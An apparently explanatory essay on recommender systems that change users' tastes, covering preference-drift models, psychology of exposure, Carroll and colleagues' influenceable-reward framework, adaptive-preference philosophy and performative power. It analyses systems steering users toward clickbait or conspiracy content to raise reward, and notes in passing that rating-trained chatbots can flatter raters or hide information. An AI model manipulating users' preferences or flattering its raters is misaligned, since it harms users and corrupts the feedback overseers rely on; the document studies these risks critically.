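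Suppose η = 0.2 and a user's affinity for an item is 0.5. If the item points along the first axis, q = (1, 0) and we can write p = (0.5, 0.866). The first showing adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the item to p, giving (0.6, 0.866), which has length 1.054. Dividing by that length gives an affinity of 0.57. The next two showings raise it to 0.64 and 0.71, and after ten showings it is 0.96.

Dean and Morgenstern derive a compact rule for these steps. If the affinity is r before a showing and r′ after it, then

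1/r′² − 1 = (1/r² − 1)/(1 + η)²

Equivalently, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the arrows by 1 + η. In the example, the angle shrinks from 60° to 55°, then 50°, then 45°.

Because the affinity approaches its maximum so quickly, a poor first choice lowers the total score only slightly. Summed over all future recommendations, the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is about 2.5 for the item that started at 0.5, and would be about 0.35 for an item that started at 0.9. Finding out what the user really liked would thus have raised the total score by about 2, the equivalent of two perfect recommendations, even if the user stayed for thousands. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that such dynamics favor policies that learn very little about people's preferences and bring those preferences into line with the platform's content.

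A service can gain by changing users' tastes because its catalogue has gaps. Every taste in this model can earn the service at most 1 per visit, and an item that exactly matched the user's original taste would earn that from the start, without changing the taste. If the closest item has an affinity of 0.8, the service would earn 0.8 per visit from a user whose taste stayed fixed, but it earns nearly 1 once the taste has drifted to the item. The user is then easier to please because the catalogue covers their taste. When each user repeatedly sees the nearest item, users with similar tastes converge on it and lose the variety they began with, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

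The biased response also limits the directions in which a service can push a user's taste. Suppose the target item lies at 100° from the user's taste, so the affinity is −0.17. Showing it would push the user further away. But if the service first shows an item halfway between them twice, the angle to the target falls just below 90°, and showing the target then moves the user toward it. This detour is worthwhile only if the target earns something extra, such as higher advertising revenue, because the service can reach an affinity of 1 by showing only the halfway item.

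Fixing the length of the arrow rules out a simpler way to raise reward, which is to make people keener. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use a model that allows it. A user's interest in a topic is a number x from 0 to 1, the content has a value r on the same scale, and after each recommendation

next x = (1 − α)x + αr

In this model, engagement is proportional to x × r, where x is the user's interest. With α = 0.1, a user with an interest of 0.4 who keeps seeing content with r = 1 produces engagement of 0.40, then 0.46, then 0.51, and eventually close to 1. A user whose interest has fallen to zero produces none. By this measure, the most profitable policy raises every user's interest to its maximum.

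De Pasquale and colleagues simulate a different rule, in which the recommender follows each user's current leaning. Users with an interest above 0.5 see content at 1, and all others see content at 0. One group starts with interests between 0.5 and 0.7 and another with interests between 0.3 and 0.5, and the two end up at opposite extremes. The rule polarises users but doesn't maximise the reward, because it drives half of them to an interest of zero. De Pasquale and colleagues also warn that the engagement formula is a simplification, because people sometimes engage with content that offends or enrages them.

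Users' tastes can also drift without a system planning for it. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender that treats tastes as fixed while its users' tastes move towards whatever it recommends. The more it favours items that already look good over trying others, the more it can polarise its users. Lankireddy and colleagues also describe a model by Kalimeris and others in which similar drift raises engagement and makes tastes less diverse. A rise in engagement after tastes change is therefore weak evidence that any person or algorithm aimed to change them. A performatively optimal policy, by contrast, chooses the direction of the drift for the reward it brings.

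### What could move people's tastes

These update rules are assumptions about people. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) draws on experimental psychology to model three effects: mere exposure, operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of made-up products in various proportions. Each further showing raised their rating of a product's proportions by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03. Their formula moves the taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item:

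next taste = taste + γ(item − taste)

(Here γ is a rate of change, not a discount factor.) Unlike Dean and Morgenstern's rule, this one doesn't depend on whether the user likes the item. With γ = 0.1 and an item of length one, an affinity of −0.2 rises to −0.08 and then to 0.03, so showing people something they dislike would be enough to make them like it. Under the biased rule with η = 0.2, the same affinity would fall to −0.24 and then to −0.28.

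The experimental evidence doesn't quite fit either update rule. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours, but hardly changed for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If tastes in videos worked similarly, a service could more easily cultivate a mild liking than overcome an aversion. *Headlines win elections* notes that the mere exposure effect is reliable at about ten presentations but reverses for some stimuli, especially at thirty or more. Neither update rule includes such a reversal, so both probably exaggerate what a service could achieve by showing one thing indefinitely.

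Whether repetition increases liking may depend on what people are doing when they see the material. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that studies finding increased liking usually show the material first and ask for judgements later. Studies in which people judge the same images repeatedly tend to find fatigue. It's unclear which kind of study a video feed resembles more, since its users watch passively but also decide every few seconds whether to keep watching.

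Operant conditioning is the tendency to do more of what has brought good results and less of what has brought bad ones. Curmei and colleagues model this with a formula in which a user's taste moves towards items that turn out better than the user's recent experience and away from items that turn out worse. In their simulations, a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating makes the user more enthusiastic at first. The user's expectations then catch up, a slightly disappointing item starts a decline, and the user loses almost all interest before the cycle begins again. A service could not count on a lasting gain from users like these. However, Curmei and colleagues found no record of such swings in the psychological literature, and they suggest that the formula may be at fault.

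They also caution that the classic conditioning experiments measured behaviour, not preferences. More direct evidence comes from experiments on operant evaluative conditioning, which test whether the consequences of people's actions change what they like. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports strong changes in likes and dislikes across seven experiments. It found little evidence that extinction, a procedure meant to weaken the learned link, undid those changes. In the one experiment that tried to reverse the effect by pairing actions with outcomes of the opposite kind, people's ratings did fall. If the tastes a recommender instils behave this way, they could outlast the recommendations that produced them, which would make it easier to make up for any losses from instilling them.

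Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness or enjoyment to drift back to a baseline after a change, works against this gain. In experiments that Curmei and colleagues compiled, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into listening, and enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three viewings of 15 seconds each. These drops are large, but they happened so quickly that they may reflect passing boredom more than a return to an underlying taste.

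In Curmei and colleagues' model of adaptation, tastes move a fixed fraction of the way back to the baseline each round, whatever the service shows. If exposure also pulls a taste towards one item, the taste settles where the two pulls balance. At the rates used in their simulations, 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, it would settle about 91% of the way from the baseline to the item. If the service then stopped showing the item and nothing else influenced the user, half of the shift would disappear in about 69 rounds.

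In the clickbait example, adaptation would have to be fast or nearly complete to remove the incentive to convert the user. Suppose that after each visit a converted user becomes discerning again with probability ρ. At a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of the extra 0.3 per visit falls from 3 to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.9ρ), counting from the first visit after conversion. The service still gains by attempting conversion unless ρ is above 0.39. Adaptation could also leave the user converted but less enthusiastic. In that case the service would still gain as long as a converted user gave clickbait more than 0.67 on average, compared with 0.9 originally.

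*Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* describes how psychologists have revised the original idea that happiness returns to a fixed baseline. People recover fully from some large shocks, but unemployment and marriage can change their well-being permanently, and both the baseline and the speed of adaptation differ from person to person. A policy that could identify which users adapt slowly would have the most to gain from them.

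A service might gain by shifting users' tastes even if no taste were worth more than another. Curmei and colleagues show this with softmax, a common rule that picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted ratings. When users' tastes are fixed, softmax gives the best possible trade-off between average ratings and variety. They then restrict it to items in the direction in which the user's taste has just moved, so that each recommendation pushes the taste further along. The restricted rule does worse than ordinary softmax when tastes are fixed, but with mere exposure at a rate of 0.1, it makes users' tastes circle through the range of items faster and scores better on both ratings and variety. A company that judged its recommender by those two measures would therefore choose the rule that keeps its users' tastes moving.

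It is hard to tell from viewing records whether any of these effects has occurred. In the experiment with bedtime reminders from celebrities, Luo and colleagues had to separate a change in what users wanted from a change in what the platform showed them. If users had just enjoyed the novelty of the reminders, the extra viewing should have concentrated on the reminder clips, but it spread to related celebrity content and lasted. That pattern fits their discovery account, but it doesn't by itself rule out that the clips acted as advertisements and gave people a new appetite for celebrities. Luo and colleagues treat that as a rival explanation to examine separately.

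## Whether an easily pleased user is worse off

A service that had converted its users to clickbait could defend itself by pointing out that the reward from each user had risen from 0.6 to 0.9 per visit. If reward measures how much people like what they see, these users like it more than before, and it is hard to say who is worse off.

However, the comparison switches judges halfway through. Each set of tastes can score both feeds:

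| Average score per visit | Only quality | Only clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| By the original tastes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| By the later tastes | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| By the tastes that each policy produces | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Quality is better by 0.3 per visit when scored by the original tastes, and clickbait is better by 0.7 when scored by the later ones, so each policy comes out ahead by the tastes it produces. This also holds over many visits. With a discount factor of 0.9, endless quality is worth 6 by the original tastes and 2 by the later ones, while endless clickbait is worth 3 by the original tastes and 9 by the later ones. The total of 7.91 that made conversion profitable doesn't match the value under either set of tastes, because it scores visits before the conversion by the original tastes and visits after it by the later ones.

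Recommenders use this mixed score because their reward is whatever the user does at the time. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on penalising preference shifts, point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well if the user stayed engaged.

### Whose tastes count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to people who change. At each step the person has a cognitive state c, which covers tastes, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions. Those actions can alter c as well as the outside world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_c, which can score any step, including steps the person lived through in a different state. The model therefore specifies how a converted user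 would rate quality content, even if no converted user ever sees any.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have. The clickbait example is ambiguous in this sense, so a designer has to decide which tastes score which steps. Three of the rules they compare add up rewards over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

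initial tastes: sum of R_c₀(step t)

tastes of the moment: sum of R_cₜ(step t)

final tastes: sum of R_c_H(step t), where c_H is the state at the end

Performative value follows the tastes-of-the-moment rule. A fourth rule accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy beats under one reward function without scoring lower under another.

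In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the content. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's tastes at that step, converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it earns 100 against 30, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead converts him. Under the final-tastes rule, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob scores the showing that converted him at 100.

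Carroll and colleagues compare the final-tastes rule to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can raise its ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

Scoring by initial tastes protects Bob only if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a believer, the best policy under this rule keeps him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Scoring by his initial tastes favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

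Two further examples complicate the picture. In one, clickbait pleases users at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. In the other, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. The table gives a best policy under each rule, with Bob starting as a non-believer and the clickbait example covering a short horizon:

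| Whose tastes count | Bob | Derek | Disillusioning clickbait | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Always show clickbait | Frighten him |
| Of the moment | Convert him | Leave him alone | Show news, then clickbait at the last step | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Push him until the last step, then stop | Show news | Leave him alone |
| Unanimous improvement | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news | Frighten him |

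Under the final-tastes rule, Derek's system stops just before the end, presumably so that he judges his years of poetry when he no longer has to live through them. Clickbait does well by initial tastes here because the users haven't been disappointed yet. In the earlier example, where discerning users scored clickbait at 0.3, judging by initial tastes would have ruled it out.

The unanimity rule, which looks like the safest of the four, permits frightening Charlie because both the calm Charlie and the frightened Charlie prefer drinking two units to drinking one. The fear lowers his score by the tastes of the moment from −1 a day to −5. The unanimity rule does not register the fear because each reward function includes its own fixed level of worry, which counts equally against both policies and drops out of the comparison. The tastes-of-the-moment rule counts the fear, so it favors leaving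 him alone.

Under unanimity, the result also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a service's default feed contains some clickbait. Adding more would lower the feed's score under the discerning tastes, and removing some would lower it under the easily pleased ones, so the rule keeps the default, whatever its share of clickbait. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

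Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight of the rules they examine either permit influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be practical. They base this on their judgements about a handful of invented cases, and say that readers may disagree with those judgements. Still, one bad case is enough to show that a rule can't be trusted everywhere.

### The case for the later tastes

The converted user's enjoyment could still be a real good. The user now has visits they rate at 0.9, and no longer has the discerning tastes that would have rated them at 0.3. The intuition behind the tastes-of-the-moment rule, as Carroll and colleagues roughly put it, is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Few people, for example, would want a music service to judge a forty-year-old's listening by what they liked at twelve. Carroll and colleagues also cite the philosopher Krister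 Bykvist, who holds that we should consider the people we could become and how each would evaluate the world they would be in. On that view, the right comparison is 0.9 against 0.6.

This defence requires the two numbers to be on the same scale. Suppose we halved both of the easily pleased user's scores, to 0.1 for quality and 0.45 for clickbait. That user would still prefer clickbait by a wide margin, but the conversion would now seem to lower the score from 0.6 to 0.45. We can't determine the right scale from either person's choices between the two feeds. Minutes watched have a common unit, but a minute may not be worth the same to both people.

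Letting people set their own scales doesn't help, because a person's earlier and later selves could keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's. Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that if Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give it a score bad enough to outweigh all the later gains. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. Giving the later tastes a weight of 0.3 is equivalent to having a population in which 30% of users are easily pleased, so quality and clickbait tie. A person who gave the later tastes a weight above 0.3 should welcome the conversion. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but worry that people who reassess the weights at every decision could make inconsistent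 plans. L. A. Paul was not convinced by the theory and argues that there is no rational basis for choices that change the self.

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker defends welfare judgements without adding up different selves' scores. He considers sequences of changes in which each step is an improvement by the person's tastes at the time. If no such sequence can lead back to its starting point, welfare economics can still work when tastes change, because a single ranking then shows which situations people can reach through improvements. If people always preferred whatever they didn't have, a service could lead them back to where they started and claim an improvement at every step.

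The clickbait example contains no such circle. But a discerning user wouldn't choose to move to clickbait, and an easily pleased user wouldn't choose to move back. If those are the only two feeds available, no sequence of improvements connects them, so this approach doesn't rank one above the other. The service can't use the users' present contentment to answer the complaint that they would have refused the change.

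### Wants that fit what is on offer

Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for withholding them. Elster calls such a preference adaptive. A similar objection applies to a service that defends an all-clickbait feed by pointing to its users' tastes, because the feed produced those tastes.

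A preface to the 2016 edition gives two of Elster's objections to making the satisfaction of wants a goal. The first is that if wants adapted without limit, we couldn't use them as a guide, because people would be satisfied whatever we did. Dean and Morgenstern's model comes close to this, since a user who starts with even a mild liking for an item ends up with almost perfect affinity for it. The second is that satisfying an adaptive preference intuitively isn't good enough. Elster thinks the fox, for example, would have been better off with the grapes.

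Amartya Sen has long applied this concern to people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation can lead people to report more wellbeing than their objective circumstances warrant. In an address published by The New York Review of Books, Sen proposes making individual freedom a central value in judging a society, in place of the utilitarian "calculus of pleasure and desire". By that standard, users lose options when every quality video is removed, even if nobody misses the videos.

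The comparison with poverty is limited, because the fox goes hungry and the poor may too, while the converted viewer gets plenty of what they now want. To say that this viewer is worse off, we need some reason to think quality content is better for them, other than that they like it. Nussbaum accepts the general point in *Women and Human Development*, where she writes that any defence of universal norms has to distinguish among the many things people desire. A platform that followed her would have to argue that some videos are more worth wanting than others, and it could not settle that from viewing records.

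### Learning to like difficult music

The same example could describe a music service, with familiar songs in place of the quality items, difficult modern quartets in place of the clickbait, and every number unchanged. A new listener prefers the songs, but each quartet may give them a taste for quartets, which they would then like more than they ever liked the songs. The optimal policy is again to convert the listener, and the gain is the same. Yet many people would call this a musical education, and hardly anyone would describe the listener as easily pleased.

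Carroll and colleagues make the same point by relabelling Bob's example. Diana is on the sofa scrolling through her phone, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. If it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no objective that uses only the rewards and transitions can get both cases right. A reader who thinks Diana is entitled to her rest can still accept the argument, because the music example, or any other acquired taste, would work just as well.

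Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases look alike partly because the model leaves out something that matters, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people as rewards.

Video can also broaden what people want. Nussbaum opens her discussion of preferences by quoting Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made films for other self-employed women. Datania says that poor women who watched videos of women like themselves doing health work concluded that they could learn to do it too. These films were meant to change their viewers' aspirations, and it would be strange to call that manipulation. Elster, in a passage quoted in Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, describes changing preferences as "a tool for self-education and manipulation alike".

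### What might separate education from manipulation

One natural test is whether the user consented to the change. A listener who signs up for a course in modern music has asked for their taste to change, whereas someone who clicks on a headline has agreed only to read one article. But what a user consents to at one time can conflict with what they consent to later. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. A change without consent is also not always bad, since people pick up good tastes from friends and teachers without having asked to.

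Awareness may be a better test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain why the fox's change of heart seems worse than what Elster calls character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their options. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences are troubling because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. An unconscious origin isn't enough, he says, because hunger and tiredness also arise without any decision and don't threaten anyone's autonomy. On a natural reading, the question is whether the taste would still have formed if the person had known what was producing it.

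A service could test this by telling some users that their feed was likely to give them a taste for clickbait. The music student would presumably carry on after a similar notice, but some acquired tastes might not survive one. The experiment with made-up products offers weak evidence for this, since repeated showings raised ratings much less when the presentation stressed how unfamiliar the product was. However, stressing unfamiliarity is quite different from telling people that someone is influencing them. Influence can also do harm when it is open, as when a gambler knows exactly what the machine is doing.

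Intent also seems to matter, but teachers intend to change their students' tastes, and a short-sighted recommender can change its users' tastes by accident. Carroll and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require finding intentions in an algorithm. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's tastes develop differently from how they would have under inaction. Both the clickbait service and the music service have this incentive. The music service would still have it if the labels were swapped and lovers of quartets yielded more reward once they had learned to like jingles, a change that a good teacher would refuse to make. This bears on whether to trust the service, but a person who comes to love quartets is no worse off for having learned to from a machine that was maximizing listening time.

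That leaves the person's own verdict. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Clickbait easily passes this test, with 0.9 against 0.2, and so would any conversion that left people grateful enough for it. Pettigrew therefore asks for agreement both before and after. That rules out clickbait, which the discerning user scores at 0.3 against 0.6, but unfortunately, by the same scores, it also rules out the quartets.

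Pettigrew's version of the test avoids this problem by distinguishing a person's local values, which are what they care about at a given time, from their global values, which also give some weight to what they care about at other times. The person only has to approve of a change by their global values. The new listener would approve of learning to like quartets, even while finding them hard going, if they gave their later tastes a weight of more than 0.3. A discerning viewer who gave a future taste for clickbait a weight of 0.1 would not approve of acquiring it, because quality scores 0.56 and clickbait 0.36 by that viewer's global values. The test now separates the two cases, but only by using a weight that isn't in the viewing or listening records. The service would have to ask users for it before their tastes changed, since afterwards the policy might have shaped the answer too.

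Even a user's honest approval beforehand may not settle whether a change leaves her worse off. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were the sort of wife who wanted to. A service that taught her to enjoy washing them would have her approval before and after. Friedman argues that she may be more autonomous if she acts on her dislike of washing the dishes and tries to change the wish.

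## How large the gain can be

A service can profit from changing its users' tastes only if it is able to change them, and a small music app whose listeners also use other services may not be. Hardt and colleagues propose a measure of this ability, called performative power, and prove that it limits how much a firm can gain by steering its users.

Let z(u) be the data of person u under the firm's current model, and let z_f(u) be the data the same person would produce if the firm deployed model f instead. A function dist measures how far apart two records are. Performative power is then

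P = the largest value, over all models f the firm could deploy, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where E averages over chance in how each person responds. Whoever applies the definition has to choose the people, the models and the distance. For viewers, z could be the minutes they spend on radical content. A power of 12 would then mean that some available model would change that figure by an average of 12 minutes per viewer, up or down. For creators, z could describe the videos they make. The investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve, or even who its competitors are.

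### From power to a bound

Suppose a firm trains a model θ_SL by supervised learning on the population D(φ) that some earlier model φ produced. How much better could the performatively optimal model θ_PO do? Splitting both performative risks into a learning term and a steering term gives

PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) = (difference in learning terms) + (difference in steering terms)

Supervised learning minimizes the loss on D(φ), so the learning term of θ_SL can't be larger than that of θ_PO. The gain is therefore at most the steering term of θ_SL minus the steering term of θ_PO.

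Each steering term compares one model's loss on two populations. Let L be the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit of distance. A steering term is then no larger in size than L times the distance between the two populations, meaning the smallest average change in records that would turn one into the other. Any deployment moves people by at most P from where they are now. If the training records come from an older model, the route from D(φ) to the new population passes through the present one, so the distance is at most 2P. There are two steering terms, which gives

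PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

If the records come from the model now in use, each distance is at most P and the factor is 2 instead of 4. The units don't matter, since measuring viewing in hours instead of minutes would divide P by 60 and multiply L by 60.

When P is zero, supervised learning does as well as the optimum, so a firm that cannot move people gains nothing by trying to steer them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, which must accept the market price, and they compare a firm with power to a price maker.

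The proof holds only if L is finite. Under squared loss, the loss becomes more sensitive to the data as the error grows, so L is finite only if forecasts and outcomes are bounded. The proof also assumes that the firm has enough data to find the best model for D(φ), and that P covers every model it might deploy.

### How loose the bound can be

In the loan version of the coin example, suppose the bank now forecasts 50% for everybody and can choose any θ from 0 to 0.5. Let the distance between two records be 1 if the applicant's repayment outcome differs and 0 if it doesn't, and assume nobody moves between groups. The largest available θ shifts each group's repayment rate by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If as few outcomes change as possible, one applicant in ten has a different outcome, so P = 0.1. Flipping an outcome changes the squared loss by 2θ, which is at most 1, so L = 1.

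The bound is therefore 0.4. The actual gain is 0.194 − 0.183 = 0.011. The bound even exceeds the supervised model's entire loss, so here it tells the bank nothing. Adding facts about the example one at a time shows where the slack comes from:

| What we take into account | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|
| Only L and P | 0.400 |
| The records come from the model now in use | 0.200 |
| Deploying the supervised model doesn't raise its own loss | 0.100 |
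| The optimal model's actual steering term | 0.044 |
| The supervised model's own favourable steering term | 0.028 |
| The optimal model's worse fit to present applicants | 0.011 |

The assumption about individual outcomes also matters, because power depends on how much each person's record changes, while the loss depends only on the population as a whole. If each applicant's repayment were a fresh random draw under every model, P would be about 0.42. Chance alone would change many outcomes, even though repayment rates would move by at most 0.1.

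A firm can also have a good deal of power and no use for it. In the clickbait example, suppose that even a feed of nothing but clickbait converts only a share P of the users. It then earns

0.3(1 − P) + 0.9P = 0.3 + 0.6P

per visit, against 0.6 for quality content. Until the service can convert more than half its users, steering gains it nothing. If it can convert all of them, it gains 0.3 per visit. The bound in that case, with L = 0.6, is 2.4.

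### What gives a firm power

Hardt and colleagues use a model called strategic classification to study what raises and lowers power. In this model, people change their features to get a better decision. For example, a video service might recommend every channel that scores above some threshold, and creators can polish their videos to raise their scores without making their channels any better for viewers.

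Suppose that channels with an original score above 5 are more likely than not to be good. Being recommended is worth 3 to a creator, the best alternative outside the service is worth 1, and each extra point of score takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale. Creators will then put in up to 2 units of effort, because being recommended is worth 2 more than the alternative. If the service sets its threshold at 5, every channel that started at 3 or above gets in. The performative optimum is a threshold of 7, which admits only channels that started at 5 or above, so the service classifies as accurately as if nobody could polish anything. A creator who started at 5 puts in 2 units of effort to get in and ends up no better off than with the outside alternative.

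The surplus limits the firm's power. If changing videos by one unit of distance lowers a creator's utility by one unit, P is at most twice the surplus, because the creator's present videos and their videos under the new rule could each differ from the originals by a distance equal to the surplus, in opposite directions. Better outside options shrink the surplus. If the alternative were also worth 3, no creator would give up any utility to adapt, and the service would have no power, even as a monopoly.

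A firm has more power when it can personalise its requirements. A single threshold of 7 has no effect on a creator who started at 9, because they are already above it, or on one who started at 2, because they give up. If the firm could set a separate requirement for each creator, it could push all of them as far as they were willing to go. Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalisation gives the firm the most power that the creators' surplus allows.

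Competition between two firms can leave neither with any power. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the firms offer identical services and creators go to whichever has the lower threshold. Each firm earns as much from a good channel as it loses on a bad one. The firms undercut each other until their losses on bad channels equal their earnings from good ones. If one firm then raises its threshold, its creators move to the other firm, where the old threshold still applies, so nobody's videos change. If it lowers its threshold, it loses money. Hardt and colleagues compare the result to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which two sellers of the same good are enough to drive the price down to cost.

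This result depends on counting only models that don't lose money. A firm willing to run at a loss for a while could lower its threshold and change what creators do. The result also depends on creators switching freely, and Hardt and colleagues note that people on real platforms tend to stick with one service. The assumption that everyone calculates perfectly also matters in the monopoly case. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that, compared with a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the optimal rules that burden participants most. The creator who gives up the whole surplus is therefore close to a worst case.

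### Many firms or a cartel

Hardt and colleagues also consider firms that share one population and one loss function. Each person picks one of C firms at random and responds only to that firm's model, so each firm has at most 1/C of a monopolist's power. In a Nash equilibrium, where no firm can lower its own loss by changing its model alone, each firm's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the equilibrium population by at most LP/C, where P is now the monopolist's power. This excess vanishes as C grows, so if all the firms use the same model, that model approaches a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would pool their power and choose the performative optimum.

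The loan example shows how quickly this happens. With C banks, the repayment rate depends on the average of their forecasts, and working out each bank's best choice gives

θ = μ/(1 − ε − ε/C)

With μ = ε = 0.2 as before:

| Banks | θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| One, or any number colluding | 0.333 | 0.1833 |
| Two | 0.286 | 0.1847 |
| Ten | 0.256 | 0.1869 |
| Very many | 0.250 | 0.1875 |

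Two banks still exaggerate because these applicants choose between them at random, so a second bank only halves the first one's power. Two video services had no power because creators move to the better offer. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much any of them can steer customers.

The result also depends on scoring every bank on the whole population, including people who went to other banks. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this set-up from ones in which each firm has its own customers, who may or may not pay attention to other firms. If each bank had its own applicants, who responded only to its forecasts, and scored itself only on them, it would be a small monopolist and choose θ = 0.333 however many banks there were. Streaming services with loyal subscribers may be closer to this case.

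Competition for users may have other benefits. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) studies markets where users choose between firms with competing classifiers. In its synthetic and real data, these markets are typically efficient and favourable to users. However, firms that optimise accuracy without accounting for their rivals can harm both themselves and the users.

Competition weakens the incentive to steer users, even where steering would help. A navigation service that guides all of a city's drivers gains by spreading them over several roads, but one that guides only 1% of them has much less reason to, because its advice barely affects traffic.

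### Measuring power from clicks

P is the largest effect that any available model can have, so the effect of a single change is a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues apply this to the order of items on a page. If swapping the first two items changes a viewer's chance of picking the first by an average of β, then P is at least β. This assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another picks.

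The value for β comes from earlier research by Narayanan and Kalyanam on search advertising. The ad with the higher score gets the first slot, so comparing ads that narrowly won it with ads that narrowly missed it isolates the effect of position. Being first rather than second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, which is 21% of the second slot's average of 0.023.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on ordinary search results. Their case study was the European Commission's action against Google, which ended in a €2.42 billion fine for demoting rival price-comparison services and displaying Google's own in a prominent box. They built a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes,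 or combined hiding with swapping. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension running. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues excluded clicks from each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while aware of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

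Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages that normally carried a shopping box, the first result lost 23% of its clicks to the box alone, 44% to the box and advertisements together, and 66% when it also moved down a place. These pages made up 3.2% of the recorded events, so the 66% is less certain than the figures for simple swaps.

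Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, without personalising them, its data would therefore support almost any of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since the result Google had originally ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

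To turn such numbers into power over a rival's business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a thought experiment. Suppose that 80% of the referrals to a price-comparison site come from Google, and that in 70% of those the site is among the top two results. Taking the 66% loss and reducing it by a fifth to be cautious, Google could redirect

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic. The first figure is realistic, as the Commission found shares of up to 82%, but the 70% is only a supposition. The participants were people whom the researchers knew or contacted by email, not a representative sample. They made only about 600 searches on Bing, where the effect of position looked larger but was much less certain.

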